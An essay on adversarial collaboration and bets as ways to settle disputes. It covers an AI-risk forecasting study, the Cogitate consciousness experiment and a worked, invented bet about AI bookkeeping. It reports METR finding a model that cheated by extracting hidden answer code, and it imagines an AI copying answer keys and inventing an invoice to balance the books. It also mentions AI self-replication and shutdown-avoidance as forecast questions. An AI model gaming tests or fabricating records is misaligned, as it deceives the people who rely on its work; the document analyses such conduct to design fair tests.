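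Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. The two groups discussed the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

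Over eight weeks, the participants argued on a private forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each of them had a video call with someone from the other group, where they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median probability before | 0.10% | 25% |
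| Median probability after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean probability before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean probability after | 0.46% | 23.8% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell.

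#### How the study scored cruxes

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scoring with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. She sees a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she would raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 15.7%. These figures are consistent, because they average out to her present estimate:

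0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

The "value of information" of the question is, in effect, the amount by which Alice expects her uncertainty to fall when she learns the answer. The uncertainty of a probability p is

−p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

This measure of uncertainty is zero when p is 0% or 100% and greatest at 50%. Alice's uncertainty would fall on average from 0.217 to about 0.213, so the question would give her about 2% of what she would learn from being told for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That was a high score for the study.

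A separate measure, the "value of discrimination", estimates how much less two people would disagree once they knew the answer to a question. One of the best questions by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could replicate by itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, or by about 5%.

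The median forecasts show why the effect is so small. Sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if METR found such an AI, but they gave that only a 1% chance. Concerned participants gave it a 25% chance, and they would lower their estimate by only a couple of percentage points if it didn't happen. Both groups therefore thought METR would probably not find such an AI, and in that case neither would change its estimate much.

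Many popular topics scored even worse. The median person in each group would learn nothing about the risk from finding out whether the United States economy grew by more than 4% a year on average until 2030, or whether governments required safety tests. Sceptics would learn most from whether superforecasters changed their minds. Among the questions with a 2030 deadline, the concerned group would learn most from whether respected alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend, changed their minds.

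#### Why views barely moved

In a final survey, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did, so misunderstanding alone did not explain their disagreement. For example, both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone as a reason to doubt that AI would cause extinction.

Both groups also expected AI to become very powerful, with a median probability of around 90% that by 2100 it would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed much more about what would follow and when. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their forecasts were much closer for a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

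Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining gap to differences in outlook that go beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on their continents.

A low starting estimate also limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think it more than 10% likely that they will soon raise their estimate to 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%. This partly explains the small scores. Participants may also have missed better questions, and the researchers invited readers to suggest some. When the study appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), its subtitle changed from the "potential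 and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to its "limits".

#### The cruxes since 2023

Most of the cruxes can't resolve to "no" before 2030, so until then only a "yes" can settle them. The clearest candidate for an early "yes" is whether AI would solve new mathematical problems, to which the median concerned participant gave a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. AI's mathematical results of 2026 fit the plain meaning of the question, though an official ruling would depend on the detailed criteria. But by the participants' own forecasts, a "yes" would leave the concerned group at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, almost exactly where they ended the study.

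In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, the more sceptical superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025. This is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about the speed of progress, but the groups' disagreement about catastrophe was not about speed in mathematics.

The METR question will be harder to settle. A LessWrong reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement couldn't tell whether copies of an AI could meet the condition just by restarting one another, or whether the AI had to break into secured private computing clusters, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. Any participants who interpreted the condition differently were forecasting different events.

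### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Opponents who can't run an experiment can still write a joint account of where they disagree. In April 2025, two groups published widely read forecasts that sharply disagreed. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others described how AI might automate AI research and then quickly surpass people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did.

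Some of them met that July at a two-day workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a statement from conversations with both sides, who rewrote it until it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

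It lists eleven points of agreement. A few concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper. Both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. They think AI could outscore experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still sometimes fail to book a flight in 2029. They consider AI at least as important as the internet. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should face audits and report more. They also want governments to watch for a secret, rapid improvement of AI by AI.

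Larger differences remain:

| Question | *AI 2027* authors | *Normal Technology* authors |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon |
| Can a company develop it in the laboratory? | Yes, and progress will speed up sharply once AI automates AI research | No, it needs experience in the real world, which limits the pace |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence that AI will soon automate AI research | Little about jobs, many of which people will do better than AI for at least 50 years |
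| How can people keep strong AGI safe? | By solving alignment, since other controls will fail | Alignment helps, but so will other controls |

Narayanan and Kapoor say their view will have failed if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within the decade, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself. *AI 2027* treats benchmarks of AI research as evidence but doesn't name a score or a date that would show it was mistaken. The two sides had promised to keep working together on measurements that could distinguish between the futures they predict, and one reader asked both what they would need to see in the next two or three years to change their minds.

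The agreement on near-term events is weaker than it sounds, because much of it concerns what is "possible" or would not surprise anyone. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance and someone who gives it 80% could both sign a statement like that, yet if the event happened, it would favour the second person's view by four to one. If the authors had put a probability on each item, they might have found the bet they were looking for.

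Opponents can also share a mistaken forecast. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Six months after they published this forecast, OpenAI announced that AI had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, and said it had done so without human input. If mathematics counts as science, the forecast was wrong almost three years before 2029. A bet between the two groups would not have tested it, because neither would have bet against it.

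*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, May 2026) introduced CRUX, a project that tests AI on long, messy real-world tasks instead of benchmarks. The *Normal Technology* side had asked for this kind of evidence. But CRUX isn't a joint test by the two camps, because the paper's eighteen authors include Narayanan and nobody from *AI 2027*.

### The Cogitate test of two theories of consciousness

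Neuroscientists have gone further and designed an experiment with their opponents. Stanislas Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central part. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a highly interconnected system, mainly towards the back of the brain.

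The Cogitate Consortium, a group led by the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics and committed to neither theory, worked with supporters of both. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that they preregistered the design, recording in advance the methods, the predictions on which the theories differed and how they would interpret each outcome. They then showed images to 256 people for varying lengths of time and measured their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and implanted electrodes.

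| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IIT | Areas at the back carry information about the image and stay active while it is visible | Largely confirmed |
| IIT | Those areas also stay synchronised with one another | Not found |
| GNWT | The prefrontal cortex carries information about what the person sees | Found for some features but not others |
| GNWT | Activity surges again when the image disappears | Mostly absent |
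| GNWT | Frontal and visual areas synchronise | Found |

idw's *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025), a press release on the study, describes the results as a challenge to core assumptions of both theories. IIT's supporters read them more favourably. They accepted that the prediction about synchronisation had failed, but argued that the results as a whole supported their main claim, that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness.

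Preregistration could not prevent this quarrel because the two sides had agreed on the predictions but not on how much each failure should count against a theory. A supporter could therefore treat the failed prediction as less important than the others. To prevent this, each side would have had to give a probability for every result in advance, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did for the Olympiad. Ferrante and colleagues concluded that the field needs a quantitative framework for testing theories.

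The agreement did not bind other researchers either. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the low point of the debate in 2023, when experts responded to the first results with an open letter calling IIT unscientific. The experiment could also provide little evidence about most rival theories, since one 2024 count found more than 200.

### Objections to the method

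The most obvious objection to adversarial collaboration is the effort it takes. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, and most had found them harder than ordinary research. They spent a long time agreeing on definitions and methods. But some had fewer arguments afterwards, and none thought the work was worse than their other research. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, nine of them only under particular circumstances. AI may reduce some of the effort, and Mellers, Yuan and colleagues have tried using it in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*.

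These answers come from people unusually likely to approve of the method. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 participants, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Scholars who suspect their theory is weak may also avoid testing it with an opponent. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise recruited people it expected to be cooperative, so its participants were probably better at listening than most people who argue about AI. This makes their failure to converge more striking. Isch and colleagues suggest inviting less prominent supporters of a theory when its leading defenders refuse, but the leaders can then say those supporters did not speak for them.

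Critics can also object that opponents will agree on a test too weak to threaten either side's position. The survey partly supports this objection. About a third of the scholars said someone had changed their beliefs, a quarter said nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. None thought the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not changed enough. Isch and colleagues knew of no collaboration in which one side had openly admitted a thorough defeat.

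They reply that many theories in the social sciences hold under some conditions and fail under others, so a draw can be the correct result. The Linda experiments support this reply, because the error appeared with some fillers and not with others. The reply is less convincing when the theories' predictions about a single event are incompatible. AI either will or won't cause a catastrophe by 2100, so the sceptics and the concerned group can't both be nearly right. In such disputes, the safeguard is the second step of the 2001 procedure. If neither side can name a plausible result that would change its mind, the opponents should look for another test before they spend money on this one.

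### Comparing the method with a bet

Consciousness research allows a direct comparison because it also produced a bet. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that someone would find the signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023, and the Cogitate results supported his concession, according to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness*. The bet cost almost nothing and had a clear winner, but it showed only that nobody had found the signature yet. The Cogitate experiment identified particular predictions that had failed, although it took years and had no winner.

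| | Public bet | Adversarial collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A stake and the time it takes to write the terms | Roughly 1,200 hours of participants' time in the AI risk study, if the median hours are typical |
| Speed | Agreed within days in some cases, but the result may take years | Months or years of work, though the opponents can decide when to gather evidence |
| Clarity | Usually one winner, if the criteria hold up | Often a mixed result with more than one interpretation |
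| What people learn | Whether a particular event happened in time | Which assumptions or conditions divide the two sides |

Opponents can use both methods, because a collaboration can uncover claims worth betting on. The METR question would make an excellent bet. The two groups' forecasts were 25% and 1%, so both would expect to profit from a bet at an implied probability of 10%, and a "yes" would favour the concerned group's forecast by 25 to 1. But that answer would be expected to close only about 5% of their gap on catastrophe. Without the collaboration, the winners could easily have mistaken winning the bet for winning the main dispute.

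## Drafting an agreement: a worked example

Ruth, who keeps the books for several small firms, says AI agents can't be trusted with a small firm's monthly bookkeeping. Ben, a software developer, says they will manage it by the end of 2028. Ruth, Ben and their bet are invented, but the research and products they argue about are real.

### From a slogan to a claim

Ruth and Ben agree that AI helps accountants. According to Stanford's business school, accountants who use AI finish monthly statements 7.5 days faster than those who use traditional methods. Ruth doubts AI can do the work with nobody checking it.

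Ben cites DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed 91.1% of 101 tasks, and passed 86.1% in all three of its runs. Ruth cites *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine leading models eight attempts at each of 160 tasks. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on every attempt.

The two tests used different models, but their tasks differ even more. One of DualEntry's example tasks is to record a single $2,400 bill. Each task in the other benchmark requires a model to find and read about seven files and give an answer that meets every one of about fourteen criteria. Benchek and colleagues also kept only the hardest companies from a larger pool. DualEntry sells accounting software and may prefer a test on which AI does well. Neither result shows how often AI would get an ordinary small firm's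 whole month right, so Ruth and Ben write their own test.

> **Clause 1 (the claim)** Ben wins if an AI system passes the test in clauses 5 to 8 by 31 December 2028. Ruth wins if the system fails it.

The words "trusted" and "manage" are gone because Ruth and Ben might never have agreed on what they meant. The later clauses have to replace them with something measurable.

### The system, the help and the budget

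> Clause 2, systems: On 1 October 2028 Ben names one AI product that any small firm can buy. He records its version, its settings and any added software, and does not change them during the test.

The product must be on sale because the dispute is about what small firms can rely on, not what an AI company has in its laboratory. Ben's record specifies the version and the harness, since either could affect the result.

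> Clause 3, human help: Ben may spend up to 40 hours setting up the system, without seeing any test material. During the test, nobody may correct, approve or complete the system's work. For each task, the system may send up to five written questions to the keeper of the test material, who answers with facts the firm's owner would know and gives no accounting advice.

Without this clause, Ruth and Ben could both claim that today's products prove them right. In an announcement by Meridian (2026), an accountant describes giving the company's AI more than 30 months of a client's neglected books and going to sleep. "I woke up and it actually did everything," he says. But according to the same announcement, the accounting firm reviews everything before it reaches a client. Puzzle (2026), a competitor, promises that nothing enters the ledger without an accountant's approval. At the manufacturer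 Pamarco, agents do about 40% of the month-end tasks while employees handle exceptions and approvals, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Take the Grunt Work Out of Pamarco’s Close*. Ben might call all three a success, and Ruth might answer that a person still checks the work in every case.

The five questions are a concession to Ben, but they also make the test more realistic, because a human bookkeeper who finds an unexplained payment asks the owner about it. Benchek and colleagues removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for clarification, and they acknowledge that this leaves out something staff accountants do constantly.

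> Clause 4, cost: The AI may cost up to $200 per task at public prices, including any drafts it discards.

Ruth charges $200 to do a small firm's books for a month. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, used the same principle for her 2026 predictions on Planned Obsolescence, allowing an AI roughly what a person would cost for the same task. A much lower limit could decide the bet by making the result depend on a model's price as well as its skill. When Benchek and colleagues capped spending at $1 per task, Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria. With a $50 cap, it met 55.2% and spent $32.36 on average. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which costs far less per token, met 47.2% with the $1 cap and gained fewer than five percentage points with the $50 cap.

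### Test material that nobody has seen

> **Clause 5. Test material.** The keeper is an accountant who works for neither bettor. She picks 24 small firms at random from clients who consent and makes a task from each firm's files for one month of 2028, with the names changed. In one task out of five, she adds a contradiction or removes a document. Until the test, she shows the files only to the judge. The judge does every task independently, and the two discard any task on which their answers differ. Twenty of the remaining tasks form the test.

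Drawing the firms by lot prevents either side from choosing how hard the test is. If Ruth picked the clients, she might remember the ones that gave her the most trouble. Using months from 2028 and keeping them private makes it unlikely that the system saw the answers in training.

The contradictions are there because strong systems now fail mainly on judgement. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, classifies the causes of wrong final figures. Among the leading agents' faulty attempts, 85% came from misreading the task or lacking professional judgement, and only 13% from errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet. Some agents paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. In Benchek and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted, because it mistook a programme director's report for the donor's written permission.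 A test with only clean, complete documents would miss many such mistakes.

The judge repeats the tasks because the answer key may be wrong. Benchek and colleagues had independent experts redo 20 of the team's tasks from scratch, and the experts disagreed with the official answer on one. If each of Ruth and Ben's 24 tasks has a 5% chance of such a fault, they have less than a 1% chance of losing more than four and being left with too few.

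### Attempts and the pass mark

> Clause 6, attempts: The system submits one set of books for each task. It may draft and check its work as often as the budget allows. If an event outside the system interrupts a task, the system starts that task again. If it submits no books for any other reason, the task counts as a failure.

A business owner who receives eight versions of the accounts, one of them correct, still needs a bookkeeper to find it. The best model in Benchek and colleagues' tests solved 21.5% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but no model solved more than about 3% of them every time. The phrase "first try" also needs a definition. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher predicts when AI will write a publishable article on its "first try", but allows two rounds of comments from colleagues.

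The last two sentences of the clause adapt a rule that Benchek and colleagues used. They gave a model zero if it ran out of budget or submitted nothing, and excluded runs that failed for outside reasons, such as a fault at the AI provider. Ruth and Ben repeat an interrupted task instead of excluding it, so the test still has 20 tasks.

> Clause 7, pass mark: The system passes a task if every account balance is within $1 of the correct figure, it reports every contradiction or missing document without inventing an entry to hide it, and ten entries the judge picks at random all cite the right documents. If the firm's written accounting policy allows more than one treatment, the judge accepts any of them. The system passes the test if it passes at least 18 of the 20 tasks.

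DualEntry allows an error of 0.5% on some numerical answers, which would be $1,000 on sales of $200,000. It also passes any answer that scores at least 0.8 out of 1, and warns that a pass doesn't prove that every detail was right. The $1 tolerance is closer to the standard in *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which required balance sheets to match to the cent. The best of the six models tested managed this 46% of the time. *FinBalance* also included sets of contradictory documents, for which the model had to report the problem instead of producing a balance sheet. The check on ten entries matters because totals can be right when the records behind them are wrong. In one part of the study, 52% of the entries with the correct account and amount cited the wrong documents.

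#### Choosing 18 out of 20

Let p be the system's true reliability, the share of such tasks it would get right over a very long run. If the tasks are equally hard and the results are independent, its chance of getting at least 18 of 20 right is

p^20 + 20 × p^19 × (1 − p) + 190 × p^18 × (1 − p)^2

The three terms are the chances of making no mistakes, one mistake and two. If the bettors required all 20, only the first term would remain.

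| True reliability | Chance of passing with 18 of 20 required | Chance of passing with 20 of 20 required |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 82% |
| 95% | 92% | 36% |
| 90% | 68% | 12% |
| 80% | 21% | 1% |
| 70% | 4% | Under 0.1% |

Ruth and Ben first have to decide how reliable a system must be to count as "trusted". They agree that 95% is enough and 80% is not. A false failure is when a 95% reliable system fails the test, which wrongly counts against Ben. A false pass is when an 80% reliable system passes, which wrongly counts against Ruth.

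Ruth at first wants 20 out of 20, because her clients expect every month to be right. That would nearly eliminate false passes, but a system that met the standard they had just agreed on would fail 64% of the time. Requiring 19 gives a 26% chance of a false failure and a 7% chance of a false pass. Requiring 18 changes these to 8% and 21%, a slightly lower total, and Ruth accepts it. She could reduce both risks by paying for a longer test. Requiring 36 out of 40 would lower them to 5% and 8%.

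Ruth could still object that 95% is a low standard. A system that reliable would get all twelve months of a year right only 54% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a wrong balance at the end of January becomes the opening balance for February, so the keeper takes one month from each firm rather than 20 months from one. Penrose Labs chose the other design in 2025 for AccountingBench, in which AI agents closed the books of a single real company. Lee cites the benchmark in *AI In Accounting* as a reason for caution before giving AI critical accounting work. Ruth and Ben's test is better for estimating how often a month goes wrong, but it can't show whether small errors build up over a year.

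The tasks aren't equally hard either. A system that never notices a contradiction would probably fail about four of the 20 tasks and lose the bet, even if it did the others perfectly. Ruth and Ben want the bet to work this way, but it means the table is only a guide.

### Cheating

> Clause 8, cheating: The system fails a task if it uses the keeper's answers, interferes with the marking or the test records, or breaks a rule in the instructions, which both bettors approve before the test. To apply this clause, the judge must identify the action in the system's records. Nobody may replace a task failed under this clause.

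A system can get the right answer in a way that the bettors never meant to allow. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

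The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. Suppose Ben's system honestly completes 17 tasks, cheats on two and fails one. The same three scoring rules would then produce different winners:

| Treatment of cheating | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | METR's 95% confidence interval | Ben's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 17 of 20, so Ruth wins |
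| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 17 of 18, or 94%, so Ben could claim a win |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | 19 of 20, so Ben wins |

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts left it with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, can underestimate ability because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. That matters less in a bet about trust, since a business owner would not want a bookkeeper who falsifies records when the work gets difficult, even one capable of doing it honestly.

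METR also believes that the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so Ruth and Ben both approve the wording in advance. Otherwise, Ruth could complain that vague instructions had excused the system's cheating, and Ben could complain that they had led it to cheat.

### The judge, and what happens if nobody runs the test

> **Clause 9. The judge.** Before signing, the bettors name one accountant as judge and another as substitute. The judge marks every task and publishes the total, with a reason for each failure.

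The judge has no money on the bet, but any accountant has some professional interest in seeing AI fail. The $1 tolerance limits how much that interest can affect the marking, and Ben can use the published reasons to check it.

> Clause 10, no test: If Ben names no system on 1 October 2028, Ruth wins. If either bettor does not pay the deposit in clause 12, the other wins. Either may concede at any time.

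"They will manage it by the end of 2028" could mean that AI will be able to do the work or that someone will have shown it doing so. The difference matters when a test costs more than anyone wants to pay. In January 2026 Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party by the end of the year. She expected some of her forecasts to be hard to test directly, and planned to rely on the judgement of friends who understood AI well. When she reviewed the forecasts that August, she marked the party "unclear" (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Agents could perhaps plan one, but only with more setup and computing than anyone would want to pay for. The two AI models she consulted disagreed about whether the forecast had probably come true already.

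Cotra had a similar problem with a forecast about AI writing a paper for a top mathematics or computer science journal. AI had proved new results, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper. Cotra called the outcome ambiguous, though she felt that AI had beaten her forecast "in spirit". That is a reasonable way to review one's own predictions, but Ruth probably wouldn't pay Ben $10,000 based on his own feeling that he had won in spirit.

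A quick trial doesn't settle what a system can do either. The Epoch AI researcher spent only 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each of three tasks from his job, and wrote that he could have done much more to improve its performance. If Ruth tried a system for an hour and it failed, Ben could say the same about her attempt.

Ruth and Ben therefore bet on a demonstration. Ben has to start it because he says the ability exists, and he can try products on old books before choosing one. If he does nothing, he loses $10,000 by default. If he goes ahead, he pays up to $5,000 towards the test and may win $10,000 instead of losing it, so the test is worth its cost to him only if he thinks the system has more than a 25% chance of passing. If he lets the date pass, readers will know that he didn't think a test was worth paying for, but they won't know what the system could have done.

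### Changes, objections and void bets

> **Clause 11, changes and objections.** The bettors may change these terms by written agreement until Ben names a system. Either bettor may object within 30 days of the judge's ruling but must name the clause at issue. The judge answers once, and that answer is final. The bet is void if a cause outside both bettors' control prevents the test from starting by 1 December 2028.

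These limits keep either side from changing the terms, or reopening the argument, once it can see who would gain.

Listing the possible endings in advance also makes it easier for someone to accept an unwelcome one. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026), a template for disputes over theories, lists endings for collaborations without an experiment. In one, the critic acknowledges that the objections didn't force fundamental revisions of the theory in the time allowed. Ruth and Ben's bet can end in four ways: a test result (pass or fail), a win by default, a concession, or a void bet.

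### Odds and payment

> Clause 12, odds and payment: Each bettor risks $10,000. By 15 October 2028, each gives a lawyer this stake plus $5,000 to fund the test. The lawyer pays both stakes to the winner within 30 days of the final ruling and returns any unspent test money in equal shares. If the bet is void, the lawyer returns each bettor's stake.

Ruth and Ben leave the odds until last because the pass mark affects them. Ben thinks there is an 80% chance that the best product in 2028 will be 95% reliable, and otherwise expects 80% reliability. Ruth gives only a 20% chance to 95% reliability, and otherwise expects 70%. Their probabilities that the system will pass are

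Ben: 0.8 × 0.925 + 0.2 × 0.206 ≈ 78%

Ruth: 0.2 × 0.925 + 0.8 × 0.035 ≈ 21%

If the test had required 20 out of 20, Ben's probability would have been 29%, with no change in his opinion of AI. If he had agreed to even odds before seeing the pass mark, he could have ended up with a bet he expected to lose. With 18 required, any implied probability between 21% and 78% gives both of them an expected profit. They choose 50%, close to the midpoint, and publish their own probabilities beside the terms.

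The stakes are large because the test is expensive. The AI may cost $4,000 in total, the judge charges $4,800 and the keeper charges $1,200, for a total of $10,000. By their own estimates, Ruth and Ben expect to gain about $11,400 between them from the bet, so they expect to come out slightly ahead. With stakes of $1,000 each, they would expect to gain about $1,100 and spend up to $10,000, though they might still think the research was worth the cost.

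Ruth and Ben deposit their stakes only when the test is about to begin, which ties up the money for a few months instead of two years. Until then, each has to trust the other to pay.

### Three borderline outcomes

Before signing, Ruth and Ben ask a friend to look for results they could disagree about. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar check for forecasting questions. A reviewer works through a checklist and then rates the question by whether people could "reasonably disagree on the resolution". The friend invents three outcomes.

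In the first, the system gets 18 tasks right, but its records show that on one of them it copied the keeper's answers from a folder she had forgotten to lock. That task fails under clause 8 because the system used her answers, even if Ben blames the keeper. The total falls to 17, so Ruth wins.

In the second, the system again gets 18 right, this time honestly, but in one of the two failures it invents a $640 supplier's invoice to make the bank balance agree. Ruth protests that nobody could trust a bookkeeper who does that. But under clause 7 an invented entry fails only that task, so Ben wins. Ruth considers asking for a rule that any invented document would lose Ben the bet. She decides to keep the clause because, although a single invention in 20 months would worry her, she knows that human bookkeepers have done worse.

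In the third, the system has passed 16 tasks and failed one when its maker withdraws the product. Under clause 6 it should start the interrupted task again, but it no longer exists. It has neither passed nor failed, because it hasn't reached 18 successes but still could have. The bet isn't void under clause 11 either, since the test has already started. Ruth would want to cancel, but Ben would refuse, because even an 80% reliable system would have had a 90% chance of getting at least two of the last three tasks right.

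No clause covers this case, so they add three sentences to clause 2:

> On the same day, Ben names a reserve product that meets the same conditions, and records the same details for it. If the first product becomes permanently unavailable during the test, its finished results stand and the reserve does the remaining tasks. If the reserve also becomes unavailable before the result is certain, the bet is void.

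The result would then come from two products, which makes it slightly weaker evidence about either. But Ben has to choose the reserve before he sees any results, so he can't wait for a bad start and then pick a better product. Neither side can tell in 2026 whom the new rule will help, and both sign.
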